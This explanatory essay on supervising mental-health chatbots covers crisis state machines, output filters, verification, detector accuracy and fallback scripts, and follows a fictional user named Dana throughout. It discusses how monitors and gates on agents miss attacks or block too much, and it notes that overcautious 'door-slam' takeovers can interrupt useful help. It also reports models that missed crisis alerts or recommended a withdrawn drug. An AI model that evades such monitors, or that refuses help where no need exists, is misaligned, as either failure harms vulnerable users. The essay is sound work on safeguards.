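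Ray tried the method on 23 judges, using 132 short instructions for agents, 35 of which were the goals of attacks. With a target of at most 5% missed attacks, every judge could meet the target only by blocking everything. With a target of 10%, the judge built on Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of legitimate instructions.

The small sample accounts for the 5% result. The usual form of the method needs at least 19 violations to certify a 5% miss rate, and Ray's splits left 17 or 18 for calibration. More examples would help, but the method also requires future cases to resemble those examples, which may be harder to achieve in a crisis service. People who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts are unlikely to be well represented in any set of examples.

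### Word lists, doses and templates

Developers can avoid some of these judgements by restricting what the model is able to send. An instruction in the model's prompt doesn't do this. *From Passive to Proactive* (2025) describes a system that interviews patients before a consultation. The system's developers told the language model not to invent medical information, but the paper acknowledges that this is guidance rather than enforcement. The following devices work outside the model.

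**Word lists.** The simplest device is a list of words or patterns that no reply may contain. Even this takes some care when a chatbot releases its text in chunks. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a filter that blocks text once it contains both patterns of a forbidden pair, such as the whole words "color" and "shape". If the text so far ends in "color", that word matches, but the match disappears if the next chunk begins with "s", making the word "colors". The filter therefore has to distinguish matches that later text can cancel from those it cannot.

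Frost proves that the filter always makes the same decision as a program that rereads the entire text before releasing each chunk. Two implementations in different programming languages matched that program in all 101,653 test cases. On a text of 16,384 characters released 64 at a time, the filter took 30 milliseconds in total, compared with 97 for rereading.

Frost, whose company develops the chatbot that uses the filter, says this is not evidence of safety in the ordinary sense. The filter misses paraphrases. It also can't retract chunks it has already released, so a reply may break off mid-sentence, which could distress a person in crisis.

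A word list becomes much less exact when developers use it to detect a topic. The moderator in CLARITY, a medical chatbot discussed below, looks for each prohibited topic with a list of words. Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues (2025) report an F₁ score of 0.95 on 10,000 messages. This score combines the share of prohibited messages that the moderator finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The result is good, but it is a measured error rate, not a theorem like Frost's about the words themselves.

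A program can easily check whether a dose of 50 is below a limit of 100. Finding every dose in ordinary prose is much harder, because phrases like "take another one before bed" also specify doses. One solution is to make the model put its proposed dose in a separate numerical field, which a program can then check against the limit.

*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes an insulin pump system in which a language model proposes a dose but has no direct access to the pump. A fixed program estimates how much insulin is still active in the patient's body and reduces any dose that would take the total over the patient's limit. Under some conditions, it sets the dose to zero.

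The program applies the limit exactly to its estimate, but the estimate comes from a formula for how insulin wears off, and that formula may not fit the patient that day. A dose of zero is not always safe either, because too little insulin can also harm people with type 1 diabetes.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a system that answers multiple-choice medical questions. If an auditor finds that the proposed drug is banned, it sends the answer back, and the system can try up to three more times. Each new answer goes through the same check, and if none is safe, the system refuses to recommend anything. The guided reply described earlier has neither safeguard. The check is useful even with strong models. In one test, a leading model recommended a drug even though its search results showed that it had been withdrawn.

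Whether a drug is suitable usually depends on the patient, so the medical system in *MDIA* (2026) checks each drug against the patient's condition before it writes a document such as a discharge leaflet. If asked to translate a leaflet that recommends loperamide, a diarrhoea drug, for a patient with a fever, it can refuse or add a warning in the leaflet's language. The developers later had to limit this check to documents that tell a patient what to take, excluding requests such as talking points for discussing vaccines with a colleague. Telling these requests apart again requires interpreting what they mean.

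**Templates.** A template is a fixed text with slots. Suppose a crisis message has one of eight opening sentences, followed by the name, phone number and opening hours of a local service from a table of 50 regions. There are 8 × 50 = 400 possible messages, and a clinician can read and approve all of them. If the model may also fill a slot with twenty tokens of its own, each of the 400 messages has about 10^94 possible versions, far too many for anyone to read.

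An even stricter limit is to have the model choose from a closed list of approved messages or actions and write nothing itself. The supervisor can then guarantee that somebody approved every message, but not that the model chose the right one.

### A crisis machine with five states

These devices limit a single reply. Developers can limit the course of a conversation with a finite state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them according to a table. The language model supplies the wording in some states and is disconnected in others.

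Here is a small machine for crises. After each message from the person, a detector returns one of three verdicts, *clear*, *unclear* or *crisis*. If the detector crashes or cannot decide, the verdict is *unclear*. The machine also responds when a counsellor joins the conversation or closes the case. Each state determines who writes the next reply:

- **Open:** the language model, with the usual checks.
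- **Ask:** the program, which sends a fixed question asking whether the person is thinking about suicide.
- **Crisis:** the program, which sends approved crisis messages and alerts a counsellor.
- **Human:** the counsellor.
- **After:** the language model, with a crisis number that the program adds to every reply.

| Current state | Clear | Unclear | Crisis | Counsellor joins | Counsellor closes case |
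|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Ask | Crisis | Human | Open |
| Ask | After | Crisis | Crisis | Human | Ask |
| Crisis | Crisis | Crisis | Crisis | Human | Crisis |
| Human | Human | Human | Human | Human | After |
| After | After | Ask | Crisis | Human | After |

With only 25 entries, we can prove things about this machine by reading the table.

*A crisis verdict always leads to an approved crisis message, unless a counsellor is already writing.* This is because every entry in the Crisis column is Crisis, except in the Human row.

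*Once the machine enters Crisis, the language model writes nothing until a counsellor has joined and closed the case.* The machine can leave Crisis only for Human, when a counsellor joins, and it can leave Human only for After, when the counsellor closes the case.

*After any verdict other than "clear", every reply the language model writes carries a crisis number.* Such a verdict moves the machine out of Open, and no other row leads back to Open. The language model writes only in Open and After, and the program adds the number to every reply it writes in After.

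These proofs hold for any language model and any detector, as long as the model cannot change the state or write to the person directly. They also establish when hand-back occurs, which a supervisor that judges each message in isolation does not determine.

Suppose Dana, the fictional user from the earlier conversation, talks to this machine. If the detector returns *clear* for the remark about the dog in turn 6, the machine stays in Open, and the language model helps with the message to Dana's sister in turn 7. In turn 8, Dana mentions suicide, and the machine enters Crisis. It stays there when Dana refuses to ring a helpline in turn 9 and says the worst has passed in turn 10. All three proven properties hold throughout, including in turns 6 and 7, when the supervisor misses the crisis.

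A better detector might return *unclear* in turn 6, and the program would then ask Dana directly about suicide. If Dana ignores the question and asks for help with the message to the sister, the detector may well find nothing alarming and return *clear*. The machine then moves to After, and the language model writes what could be a farewell letter, with a crisis number underneath. The error is in the table, where *clear* was supposed to mean that Dana had answered no, but the detector returns it for any message without warning signs. The machine needs another verdict for an unanswered question, and no proof about the existing table would have revealed that.

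The machine also can't guarantee that a counsellor will ever join. If nobody is on duty, Dana will receive approved crisis messages for as long as Dana keeps writing. Developers could add an exit after a certain number of calm messages, but then the second property would no longer hold.

The machine would depend less on the detector if it showed everyone the fixed question at the start, with yes and no buttons instead of a text box. The program would then read the answer exactly. It would still depend on people answering truthfully and not closing the app when a chatbot about sleep opens with a question about suicide.

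### Letting a solver search the rules

Real clinical rules are too numerous to check by reading a table. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) tests whether a solver can check them instead. For a rule such as "a sign of self-harm must always lead to escalation", the solver searches for a case in which such a sign does not lead to escalation. If the solver shows that no such case exists, it has proved the rule for every possible input. Otherwise, it returns the case, and a developer can run the system on it to confirm the fault.

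The researchers built 832 artificial sets of clinical rules, 612 of which contained a violation. The solver found all 612 with no false alarms, taking about 3 milliseconds each. Testing each set with 1,000 random inputs missed 43 violations. Several of these appeared only after a particular sequence of visits. For example, the system might record a patient's need for social support and later drop it before anyone had dealt with it. A chatbot that raised a crisis flag and dropped it several turns later would have the same type of fault.

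In a smaller set, a majority vote of three physicians found 16 of 20 violations. GPT-5.5, a strong language model, found all 612 in the full set, as the solver did, though it took about 6 seconds for each. The solver's advantage is that when it finds no violations, the result is a proof. GPT-5.5 has a good record, but it could still be wrong when it gives the same answer.

The researchers also translated three published medical guidelines into rules. One concerns babies aged 8 to 60 days who have a fever but look well. The solver proved that a faithful translation of this guideline would not send home a baby with a high-risk test result in any of 1,696 combinations of age and results. The researchers then left one blood test out of the discharge rule, as a programmer might by accident. The solver found a case in which the system would send home a 22-day-old baby despite an abnormal result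 on that test.

Verification software can have faults. An early version of this verifier briefly reported a rule as proved when the solver had only run out of time, and the researchers found the error because they had worked out the right answers independently.

As with the guardrail by Lyu and colleagues, the proof does not cover mistakes a language model or classifier makes when it turns free text into the data the rules use.

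Simpler rules are easier to check. Ray proves that if rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, and can test whether a counter has reached zero, no program can always tell whether a set of rules will ever block anything. If counters only go up, as with a daily spending limit, and the rules meet a few other restrictions, a program can always tell.

### Contracts between components

Engineers can state the dependence on a classifier as a contract, in which a component guarantees something as long as an assumption holds. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose such contracts for language-model agents in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. Their architecture has three layers, each of which assumes what the previous layer guarantees. One layer checks the agent's plan against its instructions and policies, another checks that the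 system is approved for the current situation, and the third controls the actions as they happen.

Bensalem and colleagues use "guarantee" to mean a lower bound on a probability. If each of the three layers works with probability 0.99 given that the ones before it have worked, the whole system works with probability 0.99³, or about 0.97.

The same arithmetic applies to the crisis machine. The detector has some probability *s* of returning *crisis* when a message shows one. If it does, and no counsellor is already writing, the machine is certain to send an approved message. A message showing a crisis therefore gets an approved reply straight away with a probability of about *s*. The proof removes one source of error, but the person's chance of getting that reply still depends on the detector.

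Contracts for agents have done well on narrower tasks. According to Bensalem and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented unsafe actions by coding agents in over 90% of cases, and Agent-C followed every rule about the order of actions in retail and airline tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that runtime monitors guarantee only the next step or the next few, and that no current system reliably ensures at scale that a task made up of safe actions is itself safe. This is a serious limitation for conversations, which can go badly even when each reply is acceptable by itself.

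### Three medical systems

CLARITY is a chatbot on a national telehealth platform that asks patients about their symptoms and refers them to a specialist. It handled 55,856 conversations in its second trial. A state machine moves each conversation between six states: greeting, collecting information, suggesting diagnoses and specialists, moderation, emergencies and free conversation. A language model writes many of the questions and explanations. In the emergency state, the system follows a fixed protocol, which in one example ends with an instruction to call an ambulance immediately.

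Shaposhnikov and colleagues define the machine mathematically but do not report proving that it follows any safety rule. The machine changes state when a transition's conditions are met, but their definition does not specify what happens if two transitions apply at once. If one leads to the emergency state and the other to a routine question, which one is applied first could matter a great deal. The researchers note that programs could search the machine for such conflicts.

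The detector is a bigger problem than the table. In tests on 682 conversations, it recognised 49% of emergencies, at a setting chosen to limit false alarms because each alarm goes to a physician on call. The state machine cannot enter the emergency state for the emergencies it misses. CLARITY partly makes up for this by showing every user a questionnaire about danger signs, whatever the detector decides, which is a step a state machine can guarantee.

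Guardrailed AMIE, a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE, takes the patient's history, but a physician must approve any individual advice before the patient receives it. A program can record whether a physician has approved a treatment plan, so it can guarantee that no plan goes out without approval.

The interview is harder to control. "Have you tried taking it with food?" is a question about the patient's history, but many patients would hear it as advice. To keep advice out of the interview, someone or something has to judge what each sentence means. The approval step guarantees that a physician agreed to the plan, but not that the physician read it carefully.

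**Nolla Health** lets an AI act more independently, but in a much narrower field. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), its system can issue new acne prescriptions in Utah without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

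The physician can block a prescription before it goes out only for the first 100 patients. A later review can lead to a correction and reveal a pattern of mistakes, but it can't prevent the mistake it finds. The short list of permitted drugs applies to every patient and is the main limit on harm. If the AI mistook another skin condition for acne, the patient would receive an unsuitable acne cream, but not some other unsuitable drug.

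It is hard to think of a list like this for a person in crisis. Nolla's list and the morphine pump's dose limit work because doctors know how the treatments affect patients, but nobody knows how messages affect someone in crisis.

### What tight limits cost

Experiments with agents give some idea of the tradeoff between safety and usefulness. Ray ran an agent through 949 tasks under attack, with and without gates that judged its actions:

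| Gate | Share of actions blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Lighter | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Stricter | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate prevented most of the successful attacks, but the agent completed about 30% fewer tasks. The lighter gate reduced task completion only slightly, and its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance. Blocking also changed what the agent did next, and some attacks succeeded only when a gate was present. Tests on recorded conversations would miss such effects, because the person in a recording cannot react when a crisis message interrupts them.

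The response to a violation also affects how many tasks the system completes. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for simulated household robots that estimates the probability of trouble ahead. When the monitor gave the language model a new prompt, unsafe behaviour fell by 65%, and the robots still completed 80% as many tasks as before. When it stopped the robot instead, unsafe behaviour fell by 94%, but the robots completed fewer tasks.

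*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small exact checks on an agent's actions can increase the number of tasks it completes, because they prevent mistakes that would silently corrupt a database and make the task impossible. These checks compare an action with recorded facts, whereas Ray's gates depended on judging whether an action looked suspicious. This suggests that when limits make a system less useful, much of the loss comes from blocking actions that should have been allowed, and that exact rules cause little loss where developers can write them.

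Restricting a model to approved messages leaves it little to decide in a conversation. Choosing one of 400 messages takes fewer than nine yes-or-no decisions, since 2⁹ is 512, while writing twenty tokens freely takes about 312 decisions. The restriction removes nearly everything that could go wrong, but also nearly everything that would make the reply an answer to this particular person.

Dana's question in turn 4, about a forgotten antidepressant tablet, shows that an exact limit can still be too strict. If a rule forbids all instructions for taking medicine, the chatbot has to send Dana elsewhere late in the evening. A better limit would let it quote the missed-dose instructions from the medicine's official leaflet. Dana would then get an answer, and a program could check the quotation exactly.

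Such a limit is harder to find for turn 9, when Dana does not want to ring a helpline. A closed list may contain a good reply, such as an offer to connect Dana by text message, but only if somebody thought of it beforehand. People refuse help for many reasons, including a bad experience with a previous call, fear of the police or a flatmate in the next room. A language model can respond to each of these, but the supervisor removes that freedom in the crisis state.

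## How the supervisor detects a crisis

The five-state crisis machine missed the crisis in Dana's turn 6, even though all its proven properties still held. How well it protects Dana depends on the detector, the part of the supervisor that decides whether a message or conversation shows a crisis.

A missed takeover happens when the detector misses a real crisis and the language model keeps writing. A false takeover happens when the detector flags something harmless. Sensitivity is the share of real crises the detector flags, so low sensitivity means many missed takeovers. Specificity is the share of non-crises it doesn't flag, so low specificity means many false takeovers.

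### Keyword rules

A keyword detector compares each message with a list of words and phrases and flags any message that contains a match. Anyone can read the list, and a developer can prove exactly which messages the detector will flag.

The same words turn up in harmless and dangerous messages. *MindGuard*, the digital-health company Sword Health's announcement of its own detector, gives the example "I feel like I'm drowning", which is usually a figure of speech. People also talk about suicide attempts from years ago. However, "She pushes me, so I push her back" contains no alarming word and can point to the abuse of an elderly relative. A list also misses misspelt words, slang its writers don't know, codes that a few friends share, and languages nobody has written a list for.

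A keyword detector flags turn 8 if Dana uses one of the listed words. It also flags the forgotten antidepressant in turn 4 if the list covers questions about extra tablets. It does not flag the remark about the dog, the message to the sister, or Dana's statement in turn 10 that the worst has passed.

### Classifiers that read one message

A trained classifier can recognise wording that is not on a keyword list. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) described an early system of this kind for the chat service of the telehealth company Cerebral in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, they began with a random sample of 200,000 patient messages and labelled messages as "crisis" or "non-crisis".

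In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter from Verily Life Sciences, where most of them work. The filter is a language model with a detailed prompt rather than a classifier trained for the task, but it does the same job. It decides whether a single message shows a crisis and, if so, assigns the message to one or more of eight types of crisis.

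The researchers used language models to write 1,800 test messages. Half showed a crisis, and half were about matters such as appointments, insurance and laboratory results. More than half contained mistakes in spelling, grammar or punctuation, as real text messages do. Two clinicians labelled them all and almost never disagreed. The researchers also ran two general-purpose filters, from OpenAI and NVIDIA, on the same messages:

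| Type of crisis | Verily: sensitivity | Verily: specificity | OpenAI: sensitivity | NVIDIA: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.419 | 0.759 |
| Abuse | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.493 | 0.948 |
| Eating-disorder behaviour | 0.880 | 0.998 | 0.272 | 0.584 |
| Neglect | 0.947 | 0.993 | 0.097 | 0.513 |
| Psychosis | 0.962 | 0.995 | 0.208 | 0.685 |
| Self-harm | 0.939 | 0.996 | 0.702 | 0.840 |
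| Substance misuse | 0.942 | 0.993 | 0.350 | 0.912 |
| Suicide | 0.944 | 0.990 | 0.675 | 0.762 |
| Violence towards others | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.916 | 1.000 |

Verily's filter missed 9 of the 900 crisis messages and raised 7 false alarms. OpenAI's missed 523 and raised one false alarm, while NVIDIA's missed 217 and raised 220. Some of these comparisons are unfair because OpenAI's and NVIDIA's general-purpose filters weren't designed to detect neglect or psychosis. But Verily's filter still did much better on suicide, which all three cover.

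I would not expect the filter to do this well in a real mental-health chatbot, though.

About 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger openly, so the test included only about 80 ambiguous ones. The harmless half of the messages dealt with routine health matters, which are easier to tell from a crisis than grief or loneliness would be. All the messages were in English, and none was part of a longer conversation.

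On 794 messages from a public NVIDIA dataset, the Verily filter's sensitivity remained high at 0.982, but its specificity fell to 0.859. The other two filters had sensitivities of 0.907 and 0.882, and the three did not differ significantly in specificity. NVIDIA had trained its own filter on this dataset, which may have improved that filter's results.

Nelson and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 0.967 and a specificity of 0.978 for suicide. These figures cover only the 898 messages that the filter had already flagged as crises, so they measure how well it distinguishes suicide from other crises.

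Indirect wording also lowers the scores of classifiers that check the chatbot's replies. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a small open-source classifier that looks for replies encouraging suicide. It was nearly perfect on 1,200 synthetic examples, but its sensitivity was about 0.89 on a smaller handmade set of indirect and coded examples. Explicit messages can be missed too. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* reports that ChatGPT Health's crisis alerts appeared inconsistently even when users described specific plans.

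A good single-message classifier would very likely flag Dana's turn 8, however Dana words it. But turns 6 and 7 on their own are just a message about a dog and a request for help with a kind note.

### Classifiers that read the whole conversation

In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) present a classifier that reads the latest message and everything before it, then returns one of three labels, which are safe, self-harm, or harm to others. They trained it on synthetic conversations. Another language model had labelled these using the whole conversation, including later turns that the classifier does not see when it is in use.

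For the test, ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three others labelled the patients' messages. Of 1,134 messages, 96.3% were safe. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the unsafe ones, the larger version of MindGuard wrongly flagged 3.1% of the safe ones. The best general-purpose filter in the comparison, Llama Guard 3 8B, wrongly flagged 6.6%. Since the test contained only about 42 unsafe messages, a few more misses would change these results noticeably.

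The Sword Health system that Areias and colleagues tested also uses this kind of classifier. It detected 92% of the conversations that contained a risk but only 57% of the individual risky turns, partly because it often first flagged a risk later than the psychologists did.

The detector might recognize Dana's crisis if it uses earlier turns as context. The remark about the dog comes after bad sleep, a separation and trouble at work, and the note to the sister comes after that remark. A classifier could reasonably flag either turn, although many people go through all of this without thinking of suicide.

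The history may not help in turn 10, because MindGuard's labels mark whether the current message introduces a new sign of risk, and "the worst has passed" arguably does not. The supervisor therefore has to keep its own record of turn 8, as the crisis machine does, instead of relying on the classifier to keep flagging the risk. MindGuard also does not connect separate conversations, so it would miss a decline that Dana revealed gradually over several weeks.

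### A second step to remove false alarms

In the Sword Health system, a reasoning model then checks each flagged message for evidence of current or future danger. Under its instructions, the model should not confirm or dismiss a risk just because the person is describing the past, and it should seek clarification when a remark is ambiguous.

Ash, the mental-health chatbot studied in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), has a similar detector. A fast model flags anything that might be relevant, and a language model then checks the flags. According to the paper, the detector has no access to the chatbot's replies or internal state, so a mistake in either cannot spread directly to the detector.

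A second step can remove alarms but cannot add any, so it never recovers a crisis that the classifier missed. Areias and colleagues measured its effect on two public datasets:

| Dataset | Sensitivity, classifier alone | Sensitivity, both steps | Specificity, classifier alone | Specificity, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Aegis 2.0 | 0.888 | 0.877 | 0.900 | 0.984 |
| CRADLE Bench | 0.890 | 0.881 | 0.925 | 0.941 |

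On the NVIDIA data, the second step removed about 84% of the false alarms and 1% of the true ones. On CRADLE Bench, which consists of Reddit posts about mental health, the second step removed only about a fifth of the false alarms. The Reddit result is probably the better indication of how the step would perform in a mental-health chatbot, where even harmless messages are often about distress.

In Dana's conversation, the second step should dismiss an alarm about the forgotten tablet. If the classifier flags the remark about the dog, the best outcome would be to ask Dana a direct question. The second step could also misclassify the remark as being only about a dog and dismiss a correct alarm.

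People who want to avoid detection can choose their words accordingly, which makes every kind of detector less reliable.

### How far judges agree

Whether a message shows a crisis is partly a matter of opinion, so researchers also measure how often judges agree. One measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

In *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, judged 3,000 chatbot replies in scripted conversations. They disagreed about whether a crisis was present on only 6.8% of the items (alpha = 0.80). Alpha was almost as high, at 0.77, for how well the chatbot had handled the crisis, but the Google model counted 9.7% of the replies to crises as failures, while the Anthropic model counted 30.8%. The models ranked the replies similarly but applied very different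 standards for what was acceptable.

The difference in agreement was much clearer among the psychologists in the study by Areias and colleagues, with an alpha of 0.79 for whether a conversation contained a risk and 0.43 for whether the chatbot had responded appropriately. This is somewhat encouraging for developers of detectors, since people at least broadly agree on what a detector should find.

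Models that agree can still be wrong. Keeman and Keeman compared the three models with a psychologist, who had flagged 12 of 173 items. Each model missed two or three of the 12 and flagged between 5 and 15 others. These numbers are only a rough guide because they rely on one psychologist, who had also helped design the test.

Keeman and Keeman also trained a smaller model to do the judging. Their first attempt failed because the crisis verdict came last in the output, and the model nearly always stopped before writing it. Moving the verdict earlier fixed the problem. A supervisor should treat a missing verdict as *unclear*, as the crisis machine does, because treating it as "no crisis" would make the supervisor fail to intervene in any emergency where the verdict is missing.

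### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when crises are rare. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a very accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

If 1% of conversations contain a suicidal crisis, then 10 of every 1,000 do. A detector with the sensitivity (0.967) and specificity (0.978) from the Verily study would flag nearly all of those 10, along with 2.2% of the other 990, which is about 22. Roughly two out of three alarms would therefore be false.

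False alarms make up a larger share of the total when the detector screens single messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. In a million messages, that is 500, and the detector would flag about 484 of them. It would also flag about 21,989 of the other 999,500, so only about 2% of its alarms would be true.

In general, if *p* is the share of cases that are crises, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of alarms that are true is

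*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

These calculations are only an illustration. The accuracy figures come from simulated messages that the filter had already flagged, the 0.05% comes from ChatGPT users, and the 1% is an assumption. The study's other figures give quite different results:

| Accuracy figures used | True and false alarms in 1,000 conversations, 10 with a crisis | Share of alarms that are true if 0.05% of messages show a crisis |
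|---|---|---|
| Suicide, among messages already flagged (0.967, 0.978) | 10 true, 22 false | 2% |
| Suicide, all 1,800 messages (0.944, 0.990) | 9 true, 10 false | 5% |
| Any crisis, all 1,800 messages (0.990, 0.992) | 10 true, 8 false | 6% |
| Any crisis, NVIDIA dataset (0.982, 0.859) | 10 true, 140 false | 0.3% |

Specificity accounts for nearly all the variation in the number of false takeovers, so developers who want to predict that number should measure specificity on harmless conversations from their own users. They should also measure it for whole conversations, because every message is another chance of a false alarm. In the study by Areias and colleagues, specificity was 0.96 for single turns but 0.85 for conversations.

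### Moving the threshold

Lowering a classifier's threshold makes it flag more messages, which reduces missed takeovers but increases false ones. In the test by Farinhas and colleagues, raising MindGuard's sensitivity from 90% to 95% increased the share of safe messages it flagged from 3.1% to 5.4%. The lower threshold caught about two more of the 42 unsafe messages and produced about 25 more false alarms.

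OpenAI's filter in the Verily study reflects the opposite trade-off. If 10 of 1,000 conversations contained a crisis, it would raise about four true alarms and one false one. Staff would rarely waste time on false alarms, but the filter would miss about six crises.

Rules have no score to adjust, but changing a definition has a similar effect. When Lyu and colleagues revised their rules and the questions that supply the facts, the specificity of their crisis signal rose from 27.6% to 60.5%, while its sensitivity fell from 94.4% to 83.3%.

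No threshold can eliminate both missed crises and false alarms. Someone who is planning suicide and someone who is not can write identical messages, so a detector that always classifies the same text the same way will be wrong about one of them.

The best choice then depends on how bad each error is. Let *q* be the share of people sending such a conversation who are in crisis, *M* the cost of a missed takeover and *F* the cost of a false one. Flagging is better on average when *qM* is greater than (1 − *q*)*F*, or

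*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed takeover is 100 times as bad as a false one, the supervisor should act whenever *q* is above about 1%. If only one in 1,000 people who write what Dana wrote is suicidal, the supervisor should not act, even though that would be the wrong decision for Dana. Nobody knows *q* for such a conversation, and engineering can't determine the ratio of *M* to *F*.

False takeovers can interrupt conversations that were helping, which is why the mental-health company SonderMind (2026) calls overcautious replies "door-slam" responses. Staff time can also limit how low a threshold can go. In the Ash study, a language model checked each conversation several times, and clinicians at first reviewed any that it flagged in at least a quarter of its runs. According to *Beyond Simulations*, this produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so the researchers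 raised the threshold to three quarters.

A supervisor can partly avoid this tradeoff by asking Dana directly, as the crisis machine does after an *unclear* verdict. Honest answers may distinguish two people whose earlier messages were identical. A mistaken question is also less disruptive than a full takeover, so the supervisor can ask more often than it takes over.

### What can be verified

The rule "if the detector raises a flag, send the script" is even easier to verify than the crisis machine's table. But verifying the detector would require an exact definition of a crisis and a proof that the detector applies it correctly to every possible conversation, and neither exists.

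In the revision by Lyu and colleagues, most of the change in the supervisor's behavior came from outside the verified rules. On 500 test conversations, applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one outcome. Keeping the old rules but rewording the questions to the language model that supplies the facts raised the number of blocked replies from 30 to 74. A solver that checked only the rules would not have detected a problem.

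Developers can estimate a detector's error rate by testing it. A detector with miss rate *m* has a (1 − *m*)ⁿ chance of catching *n* independent crises in a row. That chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of crises, developers would therefore need to test it on about 300 independent crises without a single miss. If 0.05% of messages show a crisis, they would have to search about 600,000 messages to find that many, without relying on the detector being tested. The result would apply only to similar users and to that version of the detector.

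Even then, the test would measure agreement with the people who labelled the messages, and they can misjudge the danger. Nelson and colleagues, citing two studies, describe clinicians' predictions of suicide attempts as only slightly better than chance.

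## Who or what answers after the supervisor takes over

Once the detector flags turn 8, in which Dana explicitly mentions thinking about suicide, something has to reply within a few seconds. A developer can send a fixed script, let the language model reply but show a banner beside its response, switch to another model, give the original model new instructions, or alert a person. The companies that run the large general-purpose chatbots combine several of these options and have changed the combination repeatedly since 2025.

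### A fixed script

In a fraction of a second, a program picks an approved text, fills in a local crisis number and sends the message in place of the model's draft. Developers can verify more about this fallback than about any other. They can prove that a takeover always leads to an approved text, as with the five-state crisis machine, and that the number comes from an approved table.

A helpline number may not work because the service has closed since anyone last checked the table, or because the program has the wrong country for someone who is travelling. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, leaves the upkeep of helpline numbers to ThroughLine, which maintains a directory covering more than 170 countries, according to Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users*.

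A script that refers people to a helpline also depends on the staffing of an organisation that the developer doesn't run. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* warns that people may have to wait when demand is high. According to Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) in *An update on our mental health work*, Google is giving helplines $30 million over three years to expand their capacity.

A chatbot can also give out crisis numbers without a table. In August 2025, OpenAI described ChatGPT's referrals, such as 988 in the United States and Samaritans in Britain, as "built into model behavior", meaning that the language model had learned to write them. The model may well get them right nearly every time, but developers have to measure how often it does, whereas they can prove that a table gives the right number.

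Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced in December 2024 that its chatbot would direct them to the national suicide prevention lifeline when it detected content about self-harm or suicide. According to Inquirer's *Character.AI retrains chatbot for teen safety following lawsuits* (2024), several lawsuits had accused the chatbot of causing teenagers to harm themselves and others.

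### A banner beside the model's reply

When Claude's users write about suicide or self-harm, a small classifier can trigger a banner with helplines while Claude still writes the reply. This isn't strictly a takeover, because the supervisor adds to the screen but leaves the language model in control. A developer can verify what the banner contains and that it appears under stated conditions. The reply beside it remains unverified and can conflict with it. If the banner appeared at turn 7, Dana might see a helpline number next to a well-worded farewell to a sister.

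A false alarm does little harm because the person can dismiss the banner and carry on, so the developer can set the detector's threshold low. Under Anthropic's published protocol for suicide and self-harm, the banner appears even for fiction that centres on suicide, and the company's systems also check for people who want to help someone else.

To avoid repetition, the banner doesn't reappear for about two hours after a person has seen it. Suppose a sensitive detector triggers the banner at turn 6, after the remark about the dog, and Dana dismisses it. When Dana mentions suicide openly at turn 8, a few minutes later, no banner appears, and any referral has to come from the language model. The early detection was correct, but it kept the banner from appearing at turn 8, and the banner is the only part of the response that a developer could verify.

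Jones Bell and Richardson describe a different approach in Google's chatbot Gemini, a "one-touch" panel introduced in April 2026 that lets a person call, text or chat with a crisis line or open its website. Once the panel has appeared, the option to seek help stays visible for the rest of the conversation, so Dana would still have it at turn 8. If Dana started a new conversation in the morning, though, the detector would presumably have to recognise the crisis again.

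Claude's banner may also offer a safety plan from the non-profit Koko. The plan is a short list of a person's own warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. It takes about five minutes to write and needs no staff, so a person can complete it while waiting for a helpline to answer. Anthropic recommends that people make one when they feel steadier, and directs those in immediate crisis to a helpline or the emergency services.

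### A switch to another model

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that a router would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had chosen. OpenAI's reason was that its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed safety guidelines more consistently in tests.

According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), by October 2025 the router had switched to sending sensitive messages from people using non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, so that help would arrive sooner. In December, Gizmodo's *OpenAI defaults free users to cheapest model to cut back on costs* reported that OpenAI had stopped routing such messages to reasoning models, partly on the grounds that the newer GPT-5.2 Instant could handle them better.

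A developer can verify that every flagged message goes to the chosen model, but that model is another large language model, so the switch replaces one unverified component with another. The Boeing 777's fallback had been in service for decades, whereas ChatGPT's router began switching to a different model within weeks, and none of the replies from those models were formally verified.

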